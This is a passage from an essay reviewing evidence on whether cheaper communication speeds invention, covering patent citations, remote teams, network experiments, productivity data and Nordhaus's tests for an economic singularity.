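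This supports the recombinant models, in which valuable inventions often join ideas from separate fields. It also fits the view that better selection can matter more than faster transmission, since Chinese Internet connections did not slow when Google left. But a single event in one country can coincide with other changes, and much was changing in Chinese industry and China's patent system in 2010. Losing a familiar tool may also have a larger effect than gaining it, because people have already built their work habits around it.

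### Why distance still matters

Electronic networks have not made location irrelevant, since inventors still cite nearby patents more readily than distant ones. In *Revealing the spatial extent of patent citations in the UK*, Wilkinson and Arcaute (2023) examined patents that cited British ones between 1977 and 2019. Because some industries are concentrated in a few places, they matched each citing patent with another from the same technical field and year that did not cite the British patent. Of the citing patents, 2.8% came from the same local area as the British patent, compared with only 0.4% of the matched ones.

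The influence of distance on patent citations seems to have grown. Wilkinson and Arcaute compared cited patents with matched controls and estimated how much less likely a patent was to be a genuine citation if it came from more than 25 miles away. At 50 to 100 miles, the probability fell by 6 percentage points for British patents from before 1994 and by 17.5 points for later ones. They conclude that communication technology has made inventors more dependent on meeting in person.

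But their more detailed estimates also allow a different interpretation. These estimates cover five overlapping periods, and the table shows the first, second and last.

| Distance from the cited patent | 1977–84 | 1984–91 | 2005–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–100 miles | −9 points | −5 points | −20 points |
| 250–500 miles | −13 points | −7 points | −16 points |
| More than 5,000 miles | −15 points | −9 points | −14 points |

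At more than 5,000 miles, where electronic communication saved the most time and money, the disadvantage was about the same at the end as at the beginning. But being 50 to 100 miles away became as bad as being on another continent. A simple explanation is that people either meet regularly or don't, and e-mail made all places beyond a comfortable commute roughly equal, but none as good as the same town. The estimates for the last period have a margin of error of about plus or minus 10 points, so this pattern is possible but not established.

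A strong local preference is also compatible with much long-distance learning. In these data, 90% of the citations to British patents came from outside Britain. The preference can even strengthen while long-distance contact grows. If local citations rise from 100 to 300 a year and distant ones from 1,000 to 2,000, the local share rises from 9% to 13% even though distant citations double.

Economists most often explain why proximity matters by pointing to tacit knowledge, the part of a skill that its owner cannot easily write down. An engineer can e-mail a design, but someone visiting the workshop may see at once why it fails there. Wilkinson and Arcaute cite two other explanations. People might use new technology mainly as the Boston engineers did, to keep in touch with existing contacts, who tend to live nearby. Or products might now become obsolete sooner, which would make early news more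 valuable. In either case, distance could still matter even if inventors could put everything they knew in an e-mail.

Differences between industries do not settle the matter. Distance had no clear effect on citations in biotechnology, and Wilkinson and Arcaute suggest that knowledge there is easier to codify. But distance did matter in information technology, where inventors are presumably comfortable with e-mail and good at writing things down. The biotechnology sample is also so small that an effect as large as the average could have gone undetected. Researchers also disagree about the trend. Wilkinson and Arcaute acknowledge two earlier studies that found citations becoming less local and one, of American patents, that found them becoming more local.

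Their most important result for long-run progress may concern the most-cited quarter of patents. For these, distance made no detectable difference, though being in the same local area still helped, so the best ideas apparently spread anyway. In the idea-flow models, a local bias in the use of ordinary patents would then do little harm to growth.

### Remote teams and breakthroughs

Working together at a distance may be harder than learning at a distance, but scientists collaborate remotely more than they used to. Ding and colleagues cite an estimate that the average distance between coauthors on American scientific papers rose from 78 miles in 1981 to 159 miles in 1999, while the average number of authors per paper grew from 2.8 to 4.2.

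In *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas* (2023), Yiling Lin, Carl Benedikt Frey and Lingfei Wu compared remote teams with teams in one place, using 20 million research articles and 4 million patent applications from half a century. They counted a paper as disruptive if later researchers cited it without also citing the work it had built on, as though it had replaced its predecessors. Teams spread across several cities were less likely to produce disruptive papers than teams in one place. Members of remote teams were also less likely to conceive the idea and design the research together, and tended instead to share technical tasks late in a project, such as analysing data.

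Tacit knowledge would explain this. A half-formed idea is hard to put into an e-mail, and people are more willing to say something foolish in person. But remote teams may also choose different projects. A laboratory working out a new theory has little reason to recruit a partner 1,000 miles away, whereas one that needs a particular telescope or a statistician has good reason to. In that case, the team could work apart because its project was always going to be a refinement, and distance did not make it less original.

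Team size is another possible cause, because remote teams tend to be larger and large teams tend to develop existing ideas. But it cannot explain the whole difference, which Lin and colleagues found among teams of every size. Selection of projects is harder to rule out, because doing so would require randomly assigning teams to work together or apart, which is possible in an experiment but not when studying the records of published science.

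Overall progress depends more on whether remote projects add to local work or replace it. Suppose scientists complete 100 projects a year in single laboratories, and 10 are breakthroughs. A network then enables 50 remote projects a year, of which 3 are breakthroughs. If these are additional, breakthroughs rise to 13 a year, even though their share of all projects falls from 10% to under 9%. If they replace 50 local projects, breakthroughs fall to 8. The BITNET patents suggest that remote projects added to local work, since new teams appeared and total patenting rose. However, those patents were not especially original, and scientists have limited time to divide between distant partners and local colleagues.

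### Large falls in cost and modest effects

The effects of the Penny Post and BITNET can be roughly compared. The Penny Post cut the price of some letters from ninepence to a penny. A message that took a minute by BITNET instead of three days by post arrived about 4,000 times faster, and sending one more cost the user almost nothing. If the ninefold cut had raised invention by 10%, a fairly generous figure given the British evidence, and each further ninefold cut did the same, a 4,000-fold cut would raise invention by 43%. The largest increase in output that Ding and colleagues found for any group of universities was 17%, and some of that probably came from counting shared papers more than once.

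The comparison mixes money with time, and papers with patents, but the shortfall is not surprising. Hanlon and colleagues chose the Penny Post partly because letters had few substitutes, whereas people in modern settings can switch between many similar channels, which makes the effect of any one hard to isolate. An engineer in 1983 could already telephone a colleague in another state, so using BITNET for a short question saved the price of a call rather than three days of waiting. BITNET had a much greater advantage for a tape's worth of data, which was too much to read out over the telephone, and the patterns of collaboration suggest that this is where it helped.

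Some universities gained further from BITNET's successor. Ding and colleagues used the date each university acquired an Internet domain name as a sign that it had connected. Scientists at universities ranked 26 to 50 then published 15% more papers, even after allowing for BITNET. The newer network made no measurable difference at universities outside the top 50, which had gained 6% from BITNET.

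## Controlled experiments on connected and separated groups

Universities chose when to join BITNET, and the towns that gained most from cheap postage differed from the rest in other ways too. An experimenter can avoid such problems by assigning people to groups at random and deciding who sees whose work. If connected groups then do better than separated ones by more than chance would explain, differences in talent or wealth cannot be the reason. But the experimenter usually has to set a puzzle with a known answer, small enough for volunteers to attempt in an hour or so.

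### Group size

In 2013 Maxime Derex and colleagues at the University of Montpellier tested Henrich's idea that small, isolated groups like the Tasmanians lose difficult skills. Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools* reports that the team divided 366 male students into groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 and used short videos to teach them to draw an arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net on a computer. In each of 15 rounds, each student drew one of the two, received a score, and saw the rest of the group's designs and scores. By the end, students in groups of 8 and 16 were drawing tools at least as good as those in the videos. Groups of 16 did no better than groups of 8, so the benefit of size seems to level off.

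It is less clear that larger groups were better at keeping the net in use. Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the data and concluded that larger groups did worse, because more of them had given up the net than expected for their size. In *Derex et al. reply* (2014), the Montpellier team estimated that a player working alone would have had a 20% chance of drawing a net in the last round. The table compares the groups' results with those expected from that figure if players ignore each other.

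| Group size | Groups in which someone still drew nets | Share | Share expected from independent players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 of 15 | 47% | 36% |
| 4 | 7 of 12 | 58% | 59% |
| 8 | 10 of 12 | 83% | 83% |
| 16 | 11 of 12 | 92% | 97% |

The close match counters the claim that large groups did worse. It also means that large groups kept the net mainly because they had more members who might draw one. Derex considers this the main way group size should matter. But this result is weak evidence for communication, since four separate groups of four would together have the same 97% chance of including someone who still drew nets. If contact helped, each player's chance of drawing a net should have been higher in the larger groups. It was somewhat higher, but luck alone would produce such a trend about one time in nine. Tool quality is better evidence for contact because it reflects what players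 in general achieved.

Other experiments on group size have produced conflicting results. Kempe and Mesoudi, in *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation*, found a benefit among 80 people solving jigsaw puzzles. Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, had 543 students make paper planes and found the reverse. Each student in a chain of eight "generations" studied planes from the previous generation before building one. When students saw a single earlier plane, flight distance rose by 1.21 metres from the first generation to the last. When they saw two or four, it hardly changed. People who worked alone and built eight planes in a row improved by 1.38 metres, though they got much more practice.

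The students who saw four planes had better models to copy and as much time to study each plane as the others did, yet their own planes resembled the models less. Fay and colleagues suggest that four designs at once were too much for working memory. They point out that players in the Montpellier experiment could look up the best-scoring design and ignore the rest, whereas the plane builders had to look at everything. More contacts may therefore help only people who can choose among them.

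### A task with two paths

Derex later held group size constant and varied the connections. Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, asked 144 students in groups of six to develop a remedy for a virtual virus. Players mixed three ingredients at a time and received a score for each mixture. They began with six ingredients, which make 56 possible mixtures. Two of these mixtures also unlocked a new ingredient, A1 or B1.

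A1 led to better mixtures, one of which unlocked A2, and A2 led to A3 in the same way. B1 led to B2 and then to B3. Neither path was better. After the third step, a player could advance only by combining A3 with B3, much as an inventor of the bench vise needed both the screw and the lever.

In half of the groups, all six players saw one another's results after every trial. The other groups were split into three pairs, and players saw only their partner's results for the first 36 of the 72 trials. After that, individual players visited other pairs for three trials at a time and then returned to their own pair.

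| Ingredient discovered | Fully connected groups | Partly connected groups |
|---|---|---|
| A3 | 6 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| B3 | 4 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Both, so that players could combine them | 0 of 12 | 7 of 12 |

If the type of connection made no difference, a gap as large as 0 versus 7 would occur less than one time in 200. All seven groups that found both ingredients then combined them.

The fully connected groups got stuck because of the scoring. The best mixture of starting ingredients earned 48 points, and any mixture containing A1 received a bonus of about 43. Once one player had found A1, the other five could see that it scored well and how to make it. In almost 70% of cases, players adopted a useful new ingredient within two trials of its discovery. From then on, a player who went back to look for B1 would have earned fewer points on every attempt, and players received money according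 to their total score. The fully connected groups stopped improving after 35 trials on average.

Players in pairs copied just as eagerly, but they had only one person to copy. If each of three pairs picks a path at random, all three will pick the same one a quarter of the time, and this happened in 3 of the 12 groups. In the other nine, the pairs had taken different paths and could learn from each other when the visits began. Two of those groups still failed because the visits led the pairs on the less advanced path to abandon it before anyone had finished it.

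The successful groups needed both the earlier separation and the later visits to produce the advanced remedies. Derex and Boyd also note that players could learn a new ingredient without effort, so the small groups never lost a skill. The game therefore leaves out a drawback of separation, which is that small groups can lose skills that are hard to pass on. Where that risk exists, they expect an intermediate level of contact to work best.

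*Social network architecture and the tempo of cumulative cultural evolution* (2021) supports this with simulated populations of 64 to 324. Fully connected populations took 65% longer to combine separate discoveries than sparser, randomly linked ones of the same size. Larger populations needed about 40% less time than smaller ones with the same link pattern. If the two effects multiply, a large, fully connected population in this model takes about as long as a small, sparser one (1.65 × 0.62 is about 1.02).

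### Simulations of early agreement

Theorists had warned about early copying several years before these experiments. In a 2007 model, David Lazer and Allan Friedman gave simulated agents a rugged problem, one with many solutions that no small change can improve even though better solutions exist. For example, a forecaster might find that adding the weather to a sales model or removing the price makes it worse, but doing both makes it better. Someone who tries one change at a time and keeps only those that help would miss this improvement. Agents who could see only their near neighbours' solutions eventually did better than agents who could see everyone's, because they did not all settle on the same mediocre solution.

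Scientists can also agree too early when they share evidence instead of solutions. Kevin Zollman (2007), in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, imagines four medical researchers who must choose between a familiar treatment and a new one. They put the probability that the new treatment is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66, so only the last two researchers test it. The new treatment is better, but both trials happen to suggest it is worse. Each result is 1.5 times as likely if the new treatment is worse than if it is better, so each one multiplies the odds in the new treatment's favour by two thirds.

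If everyone learns the results of both trials, even the most optimistic researcher's confidence in the new treatment drops from 0.66 to 0.46. Nobody tests it again, and further work on the old treatment can't reveal the mistake. If she had known only her own result, her confidence would have stayed at about 0.56 and she would have run another trial, which might have corrected the error. When each trial has a 40% chance of misleading, both will mislead 16% of the time.

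Zollman then simulated larger communities. Researchers arranged in a ring, each in touch with two neighbours, found the truth more often, but much more slowly, than researchers who were all in touch with each other. Every possible network of six people succeeded in 80% to 90% of runs, but the slowest took several times as long as the fastest. This matters for forecasting technological progress because a community that is right slightly more often but needs three times as long will usually have learned less by any given date.

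The advantage of fewer links also depends on how misleading the evidence is. If better trials cut the chance of a misleading result from 40% to 10%, two independent trials will both mislead only 1% of the time, so isolation can prevent few errors. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, is Less Really More?*, showed that Zollman's result does not hold when the model's settings change. They call decreasing connectivity "a robustly poor recommendation" for real communities.

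### Why the experiments disagree

Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, tested the idea on 180 data scientists and statisticians in eight trials, each with two competing groups. Participants chose which variables to include in a predictive model. One trial, on weekly sales, offered 14 variables, which allow 16,384 possible models. In one group everybody was connected, and a leaderboard showed the four best solutions. In the other, each person saw the solutions of four neighbours, so both groups had the same amount to read.

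After the first round, the average solution in the fully connected groups was 69% better, because 64% of their members had copied the best one. By the last of the 15 rounds, the sparse groups were ahead in all eight trials. Their best solutions were 20% better on average, and in four trials they found the best possible model, which no fully connected group did. Members of both kinds of group spent the same share of their turns trying something new, but those in the sparse groups started from different places, so they found 36% more distinct solutions.

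The rules of the competition contributed to this outcome. Participants could add or remove only one variable at a time, and whenever a change made the model worse, the software restored the previous one. A real data scientist can keep a worse model for a week because she thinks it will lead to a better one. Brackbill and Centola chose these restrictions to represent workplaces that demand constant improvement, and they note that studies with looser rules have reached conflicting results.

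The best-known conflicting result comes from *Collaborative learning in networks* (Mason and Watts, 2012), which reports 256 Web experiments with groups of 16 people. The groups whose networks spread information fastest did best. Participants searched a map for the most rewarding spot and, as Derex and Boyd point out, could jump from any spot to any other. A group that had settled on a low peak could find a higher one with a single lucky guess. In the remedy game, players could not guess the advanced mixtures, because the ingredients did not exist until somebody had followed both paths.

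So a rugged problem favours separation only if people are also unable or unwilling to leave a solution once they have adopted it. *Propagation of innovations in networked groups* by Mason, Jones and Goldstone (2008) had earlier reported number-guessing experiments in which networks of local cliques did better on problems that needed a broad search, and networks with more long-range links did better on problems that needed less searching.

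Whether more or less connected groups perform better also depends on how members copy each other. Barkoczi and Galesic's simulations in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (2016) produced both results from the same set of networks. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary, *What Makes Groups Successful?*, well-connected groups do better if members adopt the solution most of their contacts favour, while less connected groups do better if members copy whoever is doing best. A plausible reason is that a majority takes time to form, which gives people time to explore even when everyone is in touch.

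Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson (2025), in *Copy or collaborate?*, argue that most earlier models leave out the main benefit of talking to colleagues. Their simulated agents have different skills, and each can ask a neighbour what next steps the neighbour would see from the asking agent's position. The paper opens with the example of Einstein, who solved the problem of relativity in 1905 after a long discussion with his friend Michele Besso, even though Besso had no better theory for him to copy.

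When these agents only copied, those in a line found better solutions than those in a fully connected network. The best solution from a fully connected group of copiers was even worse than the best from the same 16 agents working alone. When the agents only collaborated, those in the fully connected network did better. With too much collaboration, good solutions stopped spreading and the average member fell behind, but a little copying fixed this in the long run. The researchers recommend that groups collaborate first and copy later.

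Akçakır and colleagues propose that this reconciles the earlier studies, treating Mason and Watts's experiment as a case of collaboration. That is only partly convincing, because Mason and Watts's players saw each other's positions and scores but did not contribute special skills. The model reproduces the direction of their result but does not establish its cause. Still, the distinction between copying and collaboration is useful for judging historical networks. A patent library mostly supports copying, while letters and e-mail also let people ask questions.

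### Puzzles with a last step

In both the remedy game and the data competition, the fully connected groups led early but fell behind later. An experimenter who had stopped the remedy game after a third of its trials, or the data competition after its first round, would have concluded that more communication is better. The historical studies may also end too early, since most follow a new network for no more than a decade. They could capture the quick gain from access and miss a later loss of variety.

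But nobody knows how to convert trials into years. The 72 trials of the remedy game took about 36 minutes, while *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* (2022) says the same processes among hunter-gatherers may take too long for scientists to observe in their lifetimes. The game also had only 16 new ingredients to find, and a group that found them all could go no further. The experiment can therefore show how far each group got, but not whether one would sustain faster growth than another.

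Open research also has protections against early agreement that these games lack. Derex and Boyd's players earned nothing for originality, whereas scientists struggle to publish work that repeats what everyone else is doing. Firms often avoid a rival's method because a patent covers it. When a popular approach stops yielding results, people have time to return to one that their predecessors dropped. But a scientist who wants to revive an unpopular approach needs money from colleagues who may not believe in it. The experiments show that full connection can reduce variety enough to stop a group's progress, but not how often this happens in science.

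### Wikipedia articles, video calls and Go openings

Two randomised studies come closer to ordinary working life. For *Science Is Shaped by Wikipedia* (2018), Neil Thompson and Douglas Hanley commissioned articles on chemistry topics that Wikipedia did not yet cover. They posted a random half online, held back the rest, and compared both sets with the text of later journal papers. Because the topics were selected at random, a topic's growing popularity could not explain the difference between the sets.

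Chemists' papers moved closer to the wording of the Wikipedia articles that were online. Thompson and Hanley estimate that Wikipedia influenced about one in every 300 words in related papers, which is a lot given how little an article costs to write. Scientists with poor access to journals gained the most, much as BITNET gave the most help to universities outside the elite.

Thompson and Hanley's experiment is about as close as anyone has come to deliberately raising the access share and measuring the effect. But wording measures whether chemists used an idea, not whether they discovered more. A chemist might describe the same experiment in clearer terms after reading a good summary. Some may also have chosen a topic they found on Wikipedia over one that Thompson and Hanley held back, so part of the measured effect may be a change of subject.

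Every team in the other study had the same task, so it bears on why remote teams produce fewer breakthroughs. Melanie Brucks and Jonathan Levav (2022), in *Virtual Communication Curbs Creative Idea Generation*, randomly assigned 602 people to work in pairs, either in the same room or over video. The pairs had five minutes to think of creative uses for a simple product. Pairs in the same room came up with about 17 ideas, roughly eight of which judges rated as creative, compared with about 15 ideas and roughly seven rated as creative for pairs on video.

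Brucks and Levav found a similar gap among 1,490 engineers at a telecommunications company with offices in five countries. They attribute the gap to the screen. People on video looked more at their partner and less around the room, which Brucks and Levav suggest also narrows their thinking. The loss was limited to generating ideas, since pairs on video were no worse at choosing the best of their ideas.

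Distance can therefore reduce originality even when the project is the same, so tacit knowledge and the choice of projects do not fully explain the remote teams' results. The effect is modest, a loss of about one idea in eight. A video call is slightly worse than a meeting for two engineers in the same building, but two engineers in different countries might not talk at all without one, in which case even the reduced number of ideas is a gain.

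Neither study ran long enough to reveal a loss of variety across a whole field. The closest evidence for such a loss is historical. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (2025) traces how players of the board game Go have begun their games over several centuries. The variety of openings was greatest after the Second World War, when players belonged to many small communities. It declined as they joined fewer and larger ones, first through international play and then through the Internet. One would expect this decline from the remedy game, but nobody assigned Go players to communities at random, and variety may also have fallen because players learned which openings lose.

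## Whether the aggregate record shows acceleration

National and worldwide totals include gains that everyone shares, which comparisons between places miss. After 1990, the cost of reaching a distant colleague or a published result fell close to zero across rich countries. If this strongly affected progress, the effect should appear in productivity statistics, the yield of research and the scientific literature.

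Acceleration would be easier to see if access improved quickly. In Jones's model, with 1−φ at 3, a sudden doubling of research efficiency initially raises growth from 1% to 2%. If the same doubling takes thirty years, growth reaches only 1.2% after ten years and 1.5% after thirty, a rise gradual enough that recessions and data revisions could obscure it.

### Productivity before and after the Internet

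*Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus 2017) shows that total factor productivity growth in the United States rose from the late nineteenth century, peaked in the 1950s and has been much lower since 1970. This growth averaged 1.0% a year from 2000 to 2014, when most Americans got broadband and then smartphones.

The record shows one burst of faster growth. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* puts output growth at about 5% a year from 1995 to 2000, compared with a norm of 3%, with productivity rising alongside. The economist Robert Gordon considers the strong productivity growth of 1996 to 2004 a temporary blip. A burst that fades after eight years is consistent with a level effect. The dates fit the spread of the Web, but they also fit a wave of investment in computers, which would have raised productivity even if the machines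 had never been connected.

*Productivity and Costs* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026) has a longer and more current series for output per hour worked, though this measure also rises when firms give each worker more equipment.

| Period | Growth in US output per hour, per year |
|---|---|
| 1947 to late 2026 | 2.2% |
| 2007 to 2019 | 1.5% |
| 2019 to late 2026 | 2.3% |

The slowest period in the table was when mobile Internet and video calls became common. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* quotes Kurzweil's 2024 book, in which he concedes that measured productivity growth has slowed since the Internet revolution of the 1990s and calls the slowdown one of the decade's great economic mysteries.

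Growth has been faster since 2019, and some see this as the start of a larger acceleration. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports the view that the economy is following a J-curve, in which firms first lose time and money reorganising around a new technology and later enter a "harvest phase". If that applies to AI, it could also have applied to the Internet, with the gains arriving decades late.

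So far, growth has only returned to its postwar average. Total factor productivity, the better proxy for technology, looks weaker. FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) lists its growth as 3.9% in 2021, −1.1% in 2022, 1.6% in 2023, 1.5% in 2024 and 0.8% in 2025. The average is 1.3%, or only 0.7% without the 2021 rebound from the pandemic. CSIS adds that output has not accelerated as it did in the 1990s. This is consistent with the official figures, in which output has grown by 2.7% a year since 2019 while hours worked have hardly increased.

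Small differences in these series deserve little weight. *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026) gives the Bureau's first estimate of productivity growth over the year to the third quarter of 2026 as 2.1%, which the Bureau revised to 2.4%. A permanent gain of a few tenths of a point from better communication would be no larger than that revision.

### The falling yield of research

Steady growth might still conceal a large contribution from networks, because research effort has changed considerably. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) measures research productivity, the growth rate of technology divided by the effort spent on it. (Jones is the Charles Jones of the growth models.) The paper calculates effort by dividing American investment in research and other intellectual property by the earnings of highly educated workers, which gives the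 number of researchers the money could have hired.

Between the 1930s and the 2000s, research effort rose 23-fold while research productivity fell 41-fold. Nearly all of the fall comes from the rise in effort, because productivity growth declined by less than half. To keep growth constant, the country has had to double its research effort about every 13 years.

Whole-economy figures could be misleading if researchers were spread over ever more products, as the Schumpeterian models assume. Bloom and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation for single technologies. The table gives a range where they used two measures of research effort.

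| Case | Period | Change in research productivity per year | Years to fall by half |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 13 |
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 10 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | −6.2% to −9.9% | 7–11 |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | −3.3% to −6.1% | 11–21 |
| New drugs | 1970–2015 | −3.5% | 20 |
| Breast cancer survival | 1975–2006 | −6.1% to −10.1% | 7–11 |
| Heart disease survival | 1968–2011 | −3.7% to −7.2% | 10–19 |

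Cotton is an exception because its research productivity rose slightly on one of two measures. Doubling chip density every two years takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, a figure Bloom and colleagues kept in their published 2020 version. Chicago Booth's *Economy-Boosting Ideas Are Increasingly Hard to Find* puts the corresponding increase for corn and soybeans at almost 24-fold.

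An OECD essay on the ensuing debate finds considerable agreement about these data. The dispute is over whether percentage growth is the right measure of ideas. If breeders add two bushels an acre every year, the gain is 2% when the yield is 100 bushels and 1% when it is 200. Measured this way, research productivity halves even though the breeders add as many bushels as before. But percentages are the right measure for a question about acceleration, because adding two bushels every year is already slower than exponential growth.

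### Did networks do little, or hide a steeper fall?

Research productivity kept falling even after researchers gained e-mail, search engines and online journals. This could mean that the Internet made little difference, or that ideas were getting harder to find even faster than the figures suggest and better communication made up part of the loss.

The aggregate data fit constant and rising research efficiency equally well, because any gain in efficiency could be offset by ideas getting harder to find more quickly. Bloom and colleagues assume that research efficiency, δ, stayed constant, and estimate a value of 3.4 for how quickly ideas get harder to find across the whole economy (their counterpart of 1−φ). If better communication instead raised δ by 1% a year throughout, the observed fall in research productivity would imply a value of about 4.0.

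The timing of the decline in research productivity gives mixed support to the more hopeful account. By Bloom and colleagues' figures, research productivity fell 8-fold between the 1960s and the 2000s but only 1.7-fold between the 1980s and the 2000s. That implies a fall of about 4.7-fold between the 1960s and the 1980s, so the decline slowed as computer networks spread. But the earlier period includes the great productivity slowdown of the 1970s, which made the fall unusually steep. And in two categories of cancer research, productivity rose substantially from 1975 to the mid-1980s, then declined while more scientists were connecting to networks.

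To separate the two accounts, researchers would need a measure of efficiency that isn't derived from growth itself. They could rank fields by how much their researchers benefit from distant colleagues' data or text. Genomics would be near the top, and breeding crops for local soils near the bottom. If networks offset a steeper decline, research productivity should have fallen more slowly after 1990 in the fields near the top, with no such change near the bottom. The estimates in the table mostly average over the years before and after 1990, so they cannot show whether this happened. Direct counts of duplicated projects would also help.

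Newer research separates the production of ideas from their effect on growth. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) matched patents to confidential census records of all American employers from 1977 to 2021. Patents per dollar of research spending rose, as did the number of breakthrough patents. A firm that increased its research spending by 10% got about 2.6% more patents in the late 1970s and about 4.8% more by the mid-2010s. The decline that earlier studies reported appears among publicly listed companies, which account for a shrinking share of patents.

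Fort and colleagues argue that the rise in patents is not simply a rise in trivial ones, because a firm's patents predict growth in its sales per worker at least as well now as they did forty years ago. Growth from sources other than a firm's own patents weakened after about 2002, and they suggest that firms may be getting less out of one another's ideas.

That suggestion matters here because a network should have made other firms' ideas more useful. It is tentative, since "everything else" also includes regulation, competition and the state of the economy. *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025) offers a way to reconcile it with the expected benefit of networks. The paper finds that the returns to research in American manufacturing rose sharply between 1976 and 2018, as did rivalry between firms and the speed at which research becomes obsolete. Faster communication could contribute to these trends,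 because a firm that learns quickly what its rivals have done can improve its own products sooner, and its rivals can make those products obsolete sooner. Researchers would then find more ideas without the economy growing faster.

### Crowded milestones and measured trends

Kurzweil's evidence for acceleration covers a much longer period than any productivity series, but his milestone charts depend on which events the compiler chose. Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, compiled many of the dates that Kurzweil used but drew the opposite conclusion from them.

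Modis fitted both an exponential and an S-curve to the milestones. On the S-curve, the pace of change peaks close to the present and then declines. In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), he argued that exponential growth in nature is generally the early part of an S-curve. The two shapes are nearly identical until the S-curve's midpoint, so a list of past events is not enough to tell which one history is following.

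A more basic problem is that people remember recent events in more detail. A chronicler might list one event from about 1,600 years ago, one from 800 years ago, and others from 400, 200, 100, 50 and 25 years ago. Each gap is half as long as the one before, so the extrapolated rate of milestones becomes infinite at the moment of writing. A chronicler with the same habit in 1500 would have produced the same curve, converging on 1500. A real acceleration should converge on the same date regardless of who compiles the list or when.

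Kurzweil replied to the charge of selection bias by plotting fifteen lists from different sources, including encyclopaedias and museums, which showed a similar trend. This rules out the quirks of a single author, but the compilers could still have shared a bias because they all looked back from roughly the same time.

Measured performance is better evidence, because nobody has to decide which years were important. *Superexponential Long-Term Trends in Information Technology* (Béla Nagy, Doyne Farmer and colleagues, 2011) examines six series on the storage, transmission and processing of information, five of which reach back to the nineteenth century. It rejects steady exponential growth in all six and finds that growth with shrinking doubling times fits the data. This independently supports Kurzweil's curve for computing. But bandwidth sped up too, so the series show communication and computing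 accelerating together without showing that either drove the other.

Kurzweil answers the S-curve objection by arguing that new paradigms keep taking over, as they have in computing. Nordhaus notes that chip speed may have improved more slowly in the decade to 2014, but he thinks parallel and cloud computing made up for this in many uses. A saturated market is also poor evidence that its technology has matured. In *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion*, Woo and Magee (2017) tracked 18 products and found that the underlying technologies kept improving at the same pace after sales to new buyers had slowed.

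Past replacements do not guarantee that a new paradigm will arrive in time, which remains an empirical question for each technology. Acceleration in computing also need not produce acceleration elsewhere. Nordhaus estimates that the cost of a standard computation fell by 53% a year between 1940 and 2014, yet total factor productivity was growing more slowly at the end of that period than at the start.

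### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

Nordhaus (2021) explains the gap by observing that an economy needs labour, energy and materials as well as information. Ever cheaper computing speeds up the whole economy only if firms can readily use it in place of those other inputs. The elasticity of substitution measures how readily they can. If it is above 1, firms respond to cheaper information capital (computers, software and the like) by using so much more of it that its share of income grows. Eventually machines produce nearly everything, including more machines, and growth accelerates without limit. If the elasticity is below 1, the scarce inputs limit growth however good computers get.

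In one simulation, he held the number of workers constant, let technology improve capital by 10% a year and set the elasticity at 1.25. Growth looked ordinary for decades, then exceeded the chart's range after about 70 years. He then proposed six signs that an economy is approaching this point, which he defined as growth above 20% a year.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) applies three of the six to newer data, along with nine measures based on other indicators or finer breakdowns.

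| Sign | Nordhaus, data to about 2015 | Stanford, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | Ambiguous | Left out as hard to measure |
| Productivity growth rises | No | No break from recent levels |
| Capital's share of income rises | Yes, but 80% only around 2100 | Strong evidence |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | No | Left out, as the ratio could move either way |
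| Information capital's share of all capital rises | Yes, but more than a century away | Strong for software and research, mild for equipment |
| Hidden gains appear outside information technology | No | Left out as hard to measure |

Overall, the Stanford group sees no decisive evidence of a transformation. Even its two "strong" ratings are weaker evidence than they seem, because the method compares recent values with what would have been likely if each indicator had stopped trending in 2010. An indicator that has only continued an old upward trend can therefore earn the top rating, and the notes describe capital's share this way.

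Labour's share of American business income fell to 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, leaving 47.3% for everything else. At the rate Nordhaus projected, 0.47 points a year, capital's share would reach 80% in about 2096, almost the same date he gave before the recent advances in AI.

This long wait is only mildly reassuring. In Nordhaus's simulation, the ratio of capital's income to labour's grows a fifth as fast as effective capital per worker. If capital starts with 40% of income and grows by 3% a year on top of the 10% improvement, its share rises by only about 0.6 points in the first year. The actual rise since 2000 has been close to half a point. The early decades of a singularity would therefore look much like a slow drift caused by housing or measurement error, both of which he mentions. Spending on information capital also reflects what firms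 expect. Wachter and Wachter report in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that the five largest American technology firms invested $380 billion in 2025 and were expected to spend about twice that in 2026, and that they risk bankruptcy if profits don't follow.

Others doubt that we can learn much about timing from such tests. One commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?* objected that Nordhaus uses a small amount of fairly recent data and makes strong assumptions about how technology works. The commenter also thought that periods of fast and slow change tend to persist, so the forty years of relative stagnation are a reason to expect more.

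Most of the six signs have little to do with communication. The Overcoming Bias post *Failed Singularity Model* observes that growth in the simulation accelerates although the rate of innovation never changes. The acceleration comes from replacing workers, so the capital share could rise whether networks are excellent or poor. Two of the signs bear on the Internet. One is productivity growth, which has not risen. The other, the sixth, addresses the complaint that statistics miss free digital services. If better information were making other industries more efficient without being recorded as an input, their productivity should have surged, but Nordhaus found no broad surge through 2014.

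### Disruption and attention in science

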